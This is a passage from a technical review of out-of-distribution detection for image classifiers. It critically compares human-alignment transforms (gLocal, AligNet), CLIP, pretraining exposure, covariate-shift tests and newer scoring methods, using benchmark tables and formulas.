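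where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The last term pulls $W$ towards a plain rescaling, which would keep the original arrangement. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by how well the transform predicted human answers, so they didn't tune these settings for detection.

A naive transform fits the human answers with only a general penalty on large weights. It kept the same nearest neighbour for 12.2% of images in ImageNet's validation set, compared with 76.3% for gLocal.

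### Results with one class as normal

The detection test treats one class of a dataset as normal and every other class as anomalous. It stores the representations of all the normal class's training images and scores each test image by its cosine distance to the five nearest stored representations. The test is repeated with each class as the normal one, and the result is the average AUROC.

Half of the tests add a class shift, in which the normal class is broad and its training and test images show different members. For example, CIFAR-100's class of large carnivores consists of bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. The detector stores images of three of these animals and must accept the other two as normal.

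The table gives AUROC before and after the gLocal transform for three large CLIP models of the same design. One was trained on OpenAI's own collection of 400 million captioned images, and the other two on public collections, LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B. The means are simple averages of the ten rows.

| Test | OpenAI data, before / after | LAION-400M, before / after | LAION-2B, before / after |
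|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.14 / 98.16 | 98.80 / 98.39 | 98.97 / 99.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.41 / 97.19 | 98.66 / 98.53 | 98.76 / 98.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 88.50 / 95.83 | 97.86 / 97.77 | 98.05 / 98.50 |
| ImageNet-30 | 98.91 / 99.75 | 99.51 / 99.69 | 99.29 / 99.74 |
| Textures | 92.02 / 94.90 | 95.54 / 96.44 | 94.87 / 96.78 |
| Entity-13, class shift | 88.54 / 93.23 | 90.79 / 92.71 | 90.33 / 93.08 |
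| Entity-30, class shift | 91.31 / 95.53 | 92.49 / 95.04 | 92.10 / 95.48 |
| Living-17, class shift | 97.31 / 97.70 | 96.56 / 96.32 | 96.96 / 97.37 |
| Nonliving-26, class shift | 84.73 / 92.53 | 90.09 / 93.18 | 88.82 / 93.54 |
| CIFAR-100, class shift | 73.69 / 87.11 | 91.09 / 92.70 | 89.73 / 93.94 |
| **Mean** | 90.16 / 95.19 | 95.14 / 96.08 | 94.79 / 96.65 |

For OpenAI's model, mean AUROC rises by 5 points, and more than half of that rise comes from the three CIFAR-100 tests. The largest gain is 13.4 points, on CIFAR-100 with class shift. If scores are normal with equal variance, that gain cuts FPR95 from roughly 77% to 52%, so the improved detector still accepts about half of the anomalies.

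The two LAION models gain much less, 0.9 and 1.9 points. Without the transform, the LAION-400M model's mean almost matches that of OpenAI's model with it, and on CIFAR-100 with class shift the LAION-400M model is 4 points better. Training on a different collection of about the same size therefore raised the average about as much as the human judgments did. A good part of the 5-point gain seems to come from correcting a weakness specific to OpenAI's CLIP model. With LAION-2B, the gain averages 3.1 points on the class-shift tests and 0.6 on the others, where there was little room for improvement.

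With the transform, the LAION-400M model lost up to 0.4 points on four tests, and a smaller CLIP model lost 1.3 points on Living-17. Networks trained on ImageNet instead of captioned images didn't improve. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that the transform can only bring out concepts a network has already learned, and that ImageNet networks may lack the ones people use.

The content of the human answers seems to matter. Fitting the transform to deliberately wrong answers either changed nothing or made later results substantially worse. But the THINGS objects probably include many of the classes in these tests, so the human answers may have carried information about the objects that counted as anomalies.

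### Which unknowns these tests contain

Class-shift tests require nearly the opposite of open-set recognition. If the known classes are bears, leopards and lions, a detector should reject a tiger in an open-set test, because it belongs to an unknown class, but accept it in a class-shift test. Representing large carnivores as similar helps with class-shift tests and probably makes open-set recognition harder.

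The other tests count close relatives as anomalies but contain few of them. CIFAR-100 has five classes in each broad group, so only 4 of the 99 anomalous classes are relatives of the normal class. A detector that performed at chance on those four and perfectly on the other 95 would have an AUROC of 98.0%. Two of the three models in the table already score above that without the transform, but most of their remaining errors could still involve close relatives. An average over all anomalies can't show whether the transform made those errors more or less common.

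Results for the naive transform suggest that losing detail has fairly little effect on scores in these tests. The next table reports few-shot accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly with five labelled examples per class, averaged over six datasets. Every test image belongs to a known class or broad group.

| CLIP model | Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
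| Smaller, OpenAI data | Match with people | 52.78% | 59.92% | 59.89% |
| | Anomaly AUROC | 89.65 | 90.75 | 91.52 |
| | Few-shot accuracy | 53.05% | 41.20% | 55.01% |
| Large, OpenAI data | Match with people | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| | Anomaly AUROC | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |
| | Few-shot accuracy | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Large, LAION-2B | Match with people | 47.50% | 60.47% | 60.38% |
| | Anomaly AUROC | 94.79 | 93.09 | 96.65 |
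| | Few-shot accuracy | 71.10% | 50.71% | 72.27% |

The naive transform raised anomaly AUROC for both of OpenAI's models but not for the third, and it cut few-shot accuracy for all three by 12 to 20 points. Telling one broad category from the rest takes less detail than telling a hundred classes apart, so a representation can lose much of its fine detail and still do better on the anomaly tests. An engineer who looked only at AUROC would have judged the transform an improvement for the two OpenAI models.

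The two transforms match human answers almost equally often, but their few-shot accuracies differ by up to 22 points. Agreement with people is therefore a poor indicator of how much useful detail a representation retains. Even with gLocal, the few-shot gains are largest where the classes are broad. On Entity-13, which has 13 broad classes, the large OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On ordinary CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, its accuracy rose by 0.8 points, and that of the LAION models fell slightly.

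### AligNet and gains in accuracy

AligNet, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, retrains whole networks instead of adding a linear step. Muttenthaler and colleagues began with a "teacher", a large network with a transform fitted to the THINGS answers. The teacher matched people on 61.7% of test triplets, close to the ceiling of 66.7% that human disagreement allows. They then

1. grouped ImageNet images into clusters by the teacher's representations;
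2. drew triplets that tended to contain two closely related images and one more distant one;
3. used the teacher's distances to estimate how likely people would be to pick each image as the odd one out;
4. trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities.

The clusters address the weakness of random triplets, because two images in a triplet are now often closely related. The retrained networks follow the class hierarchy more closely. Images of the same basic kind tend to move closer together, images that share only a broad category do so somewhat less, and images from different broad categories move apart.

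In one-shot classification, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It rose 2.7-fold on a dataset of pets for DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. Accuracy also improved on all four BREEDS tests, where the training and test images show different subclasses of each broad class, as in gLocal's class-shift tests. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, the largest gain was 9.5 percentage points.

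These tests measure accuracy and never require the network to reject an input. In BREEDS, a network scores well by accepting a new kind of animal as a member of a known group. Vaze and colleagues found that accuracy and detection often improve together, but their evidence came mostly from networks trained in similar ways. AligNet changes the distances between classes, which could improve accuracy while bringing an unknown class closer to a related known one. Testing the retrained networks on the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark would show whether this happens.

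A more human-like representation doesn't always improve accuracy either. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted a U-shaped relation, in which networks that agree with people either very often or very seldom learn better from few examples than those in between. Their argument imagines a teacher who describes a new object to a student through comparisons such as "closer to a cat than to a car". If the two disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons, each answer carries this many bits of useful information:

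$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

The number of comparisons the student needs is proportional to $1/C$. With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many as with perfect agreement, and with 30%, about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers are useless. At 90%, they are as useful as at 10% if the student knows to reverse them.

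Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The five networks most aligned with human judgments learned CIFAR-100 classes best from few examples. The five least aligned networks did better than the five closest to average alignment. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had judged.

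The evidence for the U shape is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. The theory puts the low point at 50% disagreement, but the test measured each network's distance from the average alignment of all the networks, which may not be the same point. Part of the U's left arm may also be due to one family of networks, the BEiT models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. They all had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy, and that accuracy may come from their training method. High alignment doesn't guarantee good results either, since the naive transform matched people most closely but had the lowest few-shot accuracy.

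### CLIP against image-only detectors

The third sense of "semantically better", training on text, has the largest reported advantage on ordinary OOD benchmarks. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, compared CLIP with image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. The known classes were those of ImageNet-1K, and the unknown images came from four other datasets. This table gives AUROC for the two CLIP models and for the best scoring rule, by printed average, on each classifier:

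| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, maximum logit | 91.94 | 87.36 | 84.09 | 87.56 | 87.81 |
| Vision transformer, softmax | 89.56 | 83.72 | 82.51 | 81.00 | 83.34 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 95.26 | 91.32 | 88.92 | 90.85 | 91.58 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.46 | 93.40 | 93.18 | 88.48 | 92.62 |

The better CLIP model leads the best image-only detector by 4.8 points on average, though by only 0.9 points on Textures. Average FPR95 falls from 52.60% to 32.87%. Lee and colleagues argue that CLIP does better overall because it can detect that an image looks unusual, as an image-only detector does, and also assess whether the image matches the meaning of any known class name.

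That may be right, but the comparison changes several things at once. The image classifiers learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs, CLIP from hundreds of millions of captioned ones. CLIP also received extra text at test time. For an image whose similarity to prompt $i$ is $s_i$, its score was

$$s(x) = \frac{e^{s_{\hat{k}}/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K+M} e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

where $\hat{k}$ is the best-matching known class and $\tau$ here is a softmax temperature. The sum covers the $K = 1{,}000$ class names and an equal number $M$ of prompts for things outside the list, such as "an unrelated object". An image that matches those prompts gets a lower score. The image-only detectors had no such description of the unknown. They also used only scores based on logits, although *OpenOOD v1.5* found that nearest-neighbour distance beat softmax by about 5 points on ImageNet's far-OOD sets.

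SUN and Places contain pictures of scenes, and more than half of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked showed a known object. A detector can score well on them by recognizing scenes in general, which a prompt like "a random scene" makes easy. The results are good evidence that CLIP with suitable prompts works better on these four datasets. To attribute the improvement to the text, researchers would need to compare CLIP with a network trained on the same images without their captions.

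### Whether pretraining had covered the unknown classes

A simpler explanation for CLIP's lead is that the "unknown" classes weren't new to it. Pretraining may have given CLIP features for these classes that the image classifiers never learned. This may also apply to CLIP's few-shot results.

Li and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared 54 networks, with ImageNet-1K as the known data. Among networks with about 75% accuracy or more, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD varied widely. It rose sharply for networks whose pretraining data included images similar to the unknown ones, while accuracy hardly changed. This is probably because ImageNet-OOD draws its images from ImageNet-21K, which is often used for pretraining. But the networks also differ in size, design and training method, any of which could contribute.

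A cleaner comparison keeps the network design fixed. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) contains 3.1 million images in 444 classes. They show small objects, such as wheat grains, almonds and shards of glass, falling through an industrial sorting machine, and such pictures are rare or absent on the web. In one test, seven almond-related classes were known, and the team trained a small convolutional network either from scratch or starting from ImageNet pretraining. The table shows AUROC for the two versions. The third group of unknowns comes from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures. GRAM is a scoring rule that uses statistics from many layers of the network.

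| Scoring rule | Other foods, scratch / pretrained | Non-food objects, scratch / pretrained | Everyday images, scratch / pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73.14 / 87.71 | 74.64 / 89.42 | 57.50 / 93.92 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.77 / 90.60 | 88.29 / 92.93 | 91.76 / 97.42 |
| GRAM | 91.42 / 93.57 | 94.75 / 94.08 | 99.99 / 99.90 |

With softmax, pretraining added 36 points on everyday images and about 15 on the other two groups. Krumpl and colleagues warn that familiarity with ImageNet may inflate the 36-point gain, even though the test images weren't in the training data. The 15-point gains, however, came on industrial images that ImageNet pretraining is unlikely to have covered. The almond classes had only about 9,400 training images, so the network trained from scratch may have learned poorer features. Familiarity could account for some of the extra 21 points on everyday images,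 but softmax also started close to chance there and had more room to improve. With nearest-neighbour distance, pretraining helped about equally in all three groups, which suggests generally better features more than familiarity.

Exposure can also make detection worse. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100. The unknown images came from ImageNet classes, so every network had seen similar pictures. With softmax, a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet's labels had an AUROC of 79.98%. One pretrained on the same images without labels, using MoCo v2, had an AUROC of 49.23%, no better than guessing. Their accuracies on CIFAR-100 were 73.77% and 71.91%. A network pretrained with BYOL, another label-free method, had an accuracy of 76.54%, higher than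 the labelled version, but its AUROC was lower, at 72.50%.

Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining arranges the unknown classes. Training with labels gathers each ImageNet class into a compact group, which is unlikely to fall inside the region of a CIFAR class. Without labels, the images of a class stay more scattered, and some land among images of the known classes. CLIP had the same problem in this set-up, with an AUROC of 61.06% when CIFAR-10 was the known data, compared with 95.77% for the network trained with labels.

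But when the researchers ignored the new last layer and measured nearest-neighbour distance in the frozen representation, AUROC on the CIFAR tests was at least 99.95% for every network they tried. Image quality may explain part of this, since CIFAR pictures are small and blurry when enlarged, unlike ImageNet pictures. Caltech-101 contains object photographs without this problem, and there the change in scoring still raised the MoCo network's AUROC from 85.36% to 96.36%. The network trained on labels barely changed, from 97.52% to 97.93%. Whether familiarity with the unknown classes helps therefore depends on both the scoring rule and how the network learned.

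Familiarity with the unknown classes also helps little if the network can't recognize the known ones. Krumpl and colleagues tried CLIP on the almond test without training images, using MCM, the softmax score over class names. Even with tuned prompts, it classified only 34.7% of the almond images correctly, compared with 95.5% for a small network trained on them. Its AUROC was 43.72% against other foods and 22.94% against everyday images, so it usually ranked everyday images, the kind most common in its training data, as more familiar than almonds. A version tuned on 16 training images reached 78.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 68.79% against everyday images. GRAM, applied to the network trained from scratch, separated everyday images from almonds almost perfectly.

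Pretraining exposure could explain much of CLIP's lead over image classifiers, because the classifiers were trained on far fewer kinds of object. It can't directly explain the gLocal gain, because the results before and after the transform came from the same pretrained network. But that gain may still depend on exposure if the transform works by rearranging concepts that CLIP has already learned. Researchers could test this by pretraining the same network twice, once with a set of classes removed from the data, and applying the transform to both. Removing a class from hundreds of millions of captioned images is hard, but it would be feasible with a smaller collection.

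## Whether gains carry over to other kinds of detection

A network that groups images by meaning must discard some visual information. If it represents a cat in sunlight and the same cat at night almost identically, an aeroplane is easier to detect as a new class, but a change in lighting is harder to detect. An AUROC gain on new classes may therefore come from the same property that makes covariate shifts, such as this change in lighting, harder to detect.

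Many classifiers train on flipped copies of their images, so that a cat facing left and a cat facing right get the same answer. Let $g(x)$ be the flipped version of image $x$. If training makes the representation $h$ satisfy $h(g(x)) = h(x)$ for every image, then any detection score computed from $h$ is the same for both versions, and the AUROC for telling flipped images from ordinary ones is exactly 0.5. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) calls such gaps "blind spots". Conversely, an adversarial image, altered slightly to fool a network, can look normal to a person and still change the representation drastically.

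In a full-spectrum test, the detector must accept images of known classes, altered or not, and flag only new classes, whereas in a covariate-shift detection test it must flag the altered images and accept the unaltered ones. If an alteration has no effect on a detector's scores, it doesn't lower the detector's AUROC on the full-spectrum test, but the detector's AUROC on the covariate-shift test is 0.5.

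A single score can still do well on both the altered-image and new-class tests. If unaltered known images score 0.9, altered ones 0.6 and images of new classes 0.3, AUROC is 1 on both. An engineer with only one threshold must still decide whether to put it above or below 0.6, and neither AUROC helps with that.

### Features the network never learned

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of test, because a classifier may never have learned the features needed to detect a new class. They trained a small network on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of images from those classes correctly. When dogs were the new class, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats.

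A network trained on only three classes is an extreme case. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its thousand classes, so a network trained on it has to learn much finer distinctions. To estimate how much information the representations of such networks still lack, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained to separate known from unknown images using labelled representations of both, which no real detector has. They fitted oracles to two ResNets and two vision transformers, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the unknown data, and tested them on held-out images. On the harder unknown sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. With a much larger vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%.

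Li and colleagues call one minus the oracle's AUROC the "irreducible error" of detectors that use these representations. That name is a little too strong, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary, while a nearest-neighbour detector can follow a curved one. Some of the oracle's errors may also come from ImageNet-OOD photographs with a known object in the background. But an oracle can also separate two collections by any difference in how their pictures were gathered, which would make the representation look better at recognising new classes than it is.

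### Directions that help with only one kind of unknown

A representation may contain the information needed for detection even when a detector can't extract it. Li and colleagues tested this by pooling the representations of known and unknown images and finding their principal components, the directions in which the pooled data varies most. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components and kept whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by over 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

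A simplified model shows why irrelevant directions do so much harm. Suppose known inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ independent directions, and an unknown class differs from them in only one direction, by 3. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared differences in all $d$ directions:

| Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the relevant one | 0.97 |
| 32, including the relevant one | 0.76 |
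| 512, including the relevant one | 0.58 |

When an unknown class differs from the known classes in only one of 512 directions, random variation in the other 511 almost hides the difference. Keeping only that one direction solves the problem for this class, but gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, for any class that differs only in another direction.

The real networks behaved similarly. For one vision transformer, using the top 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD raised AUROC on that dataset but lowered it substantially on Textures and iNaturalist. The gain of over 10 points therefore estimates how much AUROC could improve if the unknowns were known in advance. It also partly reflects choosing the best of four settings on the test data. A new scoring rule that does well on one collection of unknowns may rely on directions that suit that collection, and its AUROC there can't rule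 this out.

Scores based on logits, by contrast, can be low for a familiar image, as softmax was for the cat and dog side by side. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs showing several known objects with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only about 0.6. The scores can also be high for unfamiliar images. The classifiers were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on known images, so the logit-based scores did little better than chance at separating the two.

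### What training on outliers costs

Extra images could teach a network the features it lacks. Outlier Exposure, the training method whose high average hid a collapse on TinyImageNet, minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and the target $u$ gives every known class the same probability. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with images from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. Detection improved on most of the six sets of new classes, although not on handwritten digits. But accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by over 10% compared with ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered images fell too.

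Lower confidence alone would not have caused this, because the right class could still have come first. The altered images came from STL-10 and CINIC-10, which contain the same kinds of object from other collections, and from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as blur, fog and noise to CIFAR-10 images. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as the outliers did, so the network may have learned to treat ImageNet-like pictures as unfamiliar. That can't explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, because its images don't come from ImageNet. For a camera used in fog, this loss could easily outweigh the better detection of new objects, and an AUROC for new classes would not measure it.

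An explicit "anything else" class has a related limit. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

### How far the objection reaches

Classifiers learn only what separates the known classes. Modelling the known inputs themselves and flagging improbable ones doesn't solve this problem, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the known inputs scores each input by its closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, rates larger inputs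 as less probable and reaches 0.921.

A better model of the known data is therefore not always a better detector. But if the unknown inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. Someone who doesn't know where the unknowns will appear has good reason to prefer the correct model.

Theory supports a more general version of this point. Jaziri and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, among results showing that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs under every possible distribution. Learning becomes possible if we make assumptions about how known and unknown inputs are related, or restrict the rules a detector may use. Because this limit applies to every method, it isn't a reason to abandon classifiers in particular. It also doesn't rule out detectors that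 work on some kinds of unknown input, which is all most engineers need. I therefore think the evidence from Li and colleagues is a strong case against expecting one detector to work everywhere, but a weaker one against using classifiers for detection at all.

Jaziri and colleagues prove that for almost any single score, different kinds of shift can produce the same distribution of scores. For example, if the score is an input's distance from a centre, images from a dirty lens could gather to the north of the centre and images of a new kind of animal to the south, at the same distances. An alarm based on the score would then not be enough to identify which shift had occurred. The proof does not show that natural shifts produce matching scores, and the same argument would apply to any summary that gives different inputs the same values, including one made of several scores.

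The paper's experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. With ImageNet as the known data, classifiers tried to identify which of five unknown sets an image came from. Given a single ordinary detector's score, they were right about 17% to 23% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Combining the scores of ten detectors raised this to 34%. The paper's own method, DISC, reached 62%. It adds noise to an image at several levels, removes the noise with a generative model and compares the results in several ways. On CIFAR-10, however, the two approaches were effectively tied, at 70.8% for the combined scores and 71.3% for DISC.

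### When altered images count as known

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a new method on ordinary and full-spectrum benchmarks. Before computing the energy score, the method replaces the largest value in an image's representation with the average largest value among training images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. If the averages are 5, 2 and 1, a representation of (1, 9, 4) becomes (1, 5, 2). Every image ends up with the same set of values, so the score depends only on the rank order of the features rather than their size.

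The table combines these results with those from *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which reports the test in which detectors must flag altered images. All figures are average AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. The last row shows the method that Mondal and colleagues propose.

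| Detector | New classes | Full spectrum | Altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.55 | 67.71 | 67.99 |
| Temperature scaling | 83.39 | 68.16 | 71.73 |
| Energy | 84.03 | 66.67 | 69.04 |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.55 | 66.34 | 68.09 |
| GradNorm | 83.34 | 75.17 | 65.17 |
| ASH | 88.71 | 76.25 | 70.44 |
| Ranked activation shift | 86.55 | 70.25 | Untested |
| Piecewise linear shaping | 89.00 | Untested | 71.23 |

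Ranked activation shift beats energy by 2.5 points on new classes and keeps its lead on the full spectrum, at 3.6 points. On ImageNet-200, that lead grows from 2.0 points to 4.7. Energy does not keep its lead over softmax, going from 2.5 points ahead on new classes to 1.0 behind on the full spectrum.

Every detector does far worse once altered images count as known. Full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for unaltered and altered known images. The energy detector's AUROC falls from 84.03 to 66.67, so if about half of the known images are altered, its AUROC for altered images against new classes is about 49. That is close to chance, which means the detector can barely separate altered images of known classes, such as drawings of known animals, from photographs of unknown ones.

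On the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, ranked activation shift had a full-spectrum AUROC of 51.45%, slightly below energy's 52.93%. Its higher average comes from the other four sets. An engineer who has to accept foggy pictures of known objects and reject objects from closely related new classes would gain nothing by switching from energy to ranked activation shift.

GradNorm, by contrast, is second best in the table on the full spectrum and worst at flagging altered images, as expected from a score that responds less to alterations. ASH does well in all three columns, so a detector can meet both demands reasonably well on one network. But ASH's performance doesn't carry over to every network. One version of ASH multiplies the representation by a factor based on the ratio of the sum of all its values to the sum of its largest ones. That ratio stops being meaningful when many values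 are negative, as they can be in vision transformers. On one such transformer, this version had an AUROC of 22.68% on new classes, against 81.48% for ranked activation shift.

Ranked activation shift also avoids the drawback of Outlier Exposure, because it doesn't change how the network is trained. Using the modified representation for classification lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.17% to 76.04%, and accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images stayed about the same.

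### When altered images must be flagged

Mondal and colleagues start from a theory of what a detection feature should contain. Let $Z$ be a value in the original representation, $\tilde{Z}$ the new feature, and $Y$ an indicator of whether the input is known or unknown. They choose $\tilde{Z}$ to minimise

$$L = -D_{KL} + \alpha\big[I(Z;\tilde{Z}) - \beta\, I(\tilde{Z};Y)\big]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the distributions of $\tilde{Z}$ are for known and unknown inputs, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The loss rewards features that separate the two groups and penalises any further detail. Minimising it requires an assumption about the distribution of unknown inputs, and different assumptions lead to different features, much as the learnability results suggest.

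For practical use, they replace the exact solution with a function made of three straight segments and apply it to every value in the representation before computing the energy score. They tuned its seven parameters on known images and 1,763 unknown images from OpenImage-O. One of the five ImageNet test sets also comes from OpenImage-O, so part of the gain on new classes may be due to tuning on images from the same source.

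The method's lead over energy is 5.0 points on new classes and 2.2 points on altered images. Mondal and colleagues used eight sets of altered images without retuning the method for them:

| Images to flag | Energy | Piecewise linear shaping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 82.54 | 84.70 | +2.16 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 58.63 | 58.09 | −0.54 |
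| Drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 87.03 | 86.27 | −0.76 |
| Adversarial images, AutoAttack | 84.95 | 86.70 | +1.75 |
| Adversarial images, PGD | 57.45 | 62.09 | +4.64 |
| Generated images, Stable Diffusion | 73.10 | 72.03 | −1.07 |
| Generated images, BigGAN | 42.39 | 53.97 | +11.58 |
| Photographs with several labels | 66.20 | 65.99 | −0.21 |
| **Mean** | 69.04 | 71.23 | +2.19 |

The new method is worse than energy on four of the eight sets, and about two thirds of the average gain comes from BigGAN. On that set, energy ranked generated images as more familiar than real ones, and the new method raised the AUROC to slightly above chance. Without BigGAN, the average gain is 0.9 points. Overall, the method does no worse than energy at finding altered images, but most of its advantage on new classes does not carry over.

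Temperature scaling ranks twelfth among 21 methods on new classes but first here. Its first place also depends on BigGAN, where it scored 61.56%. It averages half a point above the new method over all eight sets, but half a point below it when BigGAN is left out.

Researchers disagree about whether the last set in the table counts as a shift. Mondal and colleagues follow the BROAD benchmark, which treats photographs with several labels as inputs to flag. Li and colleagues treat such photographs as known and count flagging them as a failure. A detector that flags them would therefore look better in the first paper and worse in the second.

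### What earlier layers retain

Most of these detectors use the representation just before a network's last layer, where training has removed much of what doesn't affect the label. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use earlier layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a representation with a limited number of active features and then reconstruct it. For each chosen layer $l$, the method compares an image's features $z_l$ with the average features $\mu_{\hat{c},l}$ of the class the classifier predicts:

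$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat{c},l}\rVert}$$

The score is the average cosine similarity over the layers in the set $L$.

Karmacharya and colleagues compared the method with seven others on new classes and on three sets of altered ImageNet images, which detectors had to flag. The method had the best average AUROC for both kinds of shift, on a vision transformer and on a ResNet-50. In the transformer, earlier layers were best at separating corrupted photographs and textures, while the last layer was best at separating the new classes in NINCO and drawings of known classes. Adding earlier layers to the last one raised AUROC on every dataset.

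Much of the method's success on "new classes", though, comes from pictures that also look very different from the training images, which is where earlier layers should help most. On the transformer, it averaged 92.4% on new classes, 3.0 points above the Mahalanobis distance. Its lead averaged 5.3 points on textures, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and chest X-rays, but only 0.8 points on the other four sets, which include NINCO and the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. On the ResNet-50, it scored 64.3% on the hard split, against 72.5% for the maximum logit.

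GRAM, which also uses many layers, shows the same pattern more strongly. In the tests by Mondal and colleagues, it had the highest AUROC on corrupted photographs, at 88.04%, but ranked eighteenth of 21 methods on new classes, at 72.50%.

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* makes covariate shift the only target. It uses an intermediate layer of a vision transformer and gives a formula for how hard the task is. With equal numbers of original and shifted images, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is

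$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A slight change in a camera's sensor might give a TV of 0.2, and then even the best detector would be wrong 40% of the time on single images.

The paper's method needs no labelled examples of the shift, but it needs a pool of unlabelled images that contains both original and shifted ones, so it can't help with the very first unusual image. It starts with two groups, the images closest to the known data and those farthest from it. It then repeatedly adds images to whichever group is nearer, and stops when the shifted group no longer gains new structure. This gets around part of the objection by Li and colleagues, because the unlabelled pool shows which differences matter where the detector will be used.

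### Catching a classifier's mistakes

Many users care less about whether an input is new than about whether they can trust the answer. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, describe a shift in recent research towards such failure detection. Better detection of new classes doesn't guarantee better detection of failures. Suppose a test has two correctly classified known images, R, one misclassified known image, W, and one image of a new class, U:

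| Ranking, most familiar first | AUROC for new classes | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| R, R, U, W | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| R, W, R, U | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The second detector finds the new class perfectly because it gives the misclassified image more confidence than it should. The maximum logit's small lead over softmax on ImageNet-OOD came about in the same way, and so did more than half of ODIN's lead in the tests by Cen and colleagues.

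Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*. They judged confidence scores by how well the scores filtered out wrong answers, whether the cause was an ordinary mistake, an altered image or a new class. The plain softmax score performed best overall, although for years new methods had reported gains over it on narrower tests. It is sensitive to doubt between known classes, which is a weakness when finding new objects but helps in finding mistakes.

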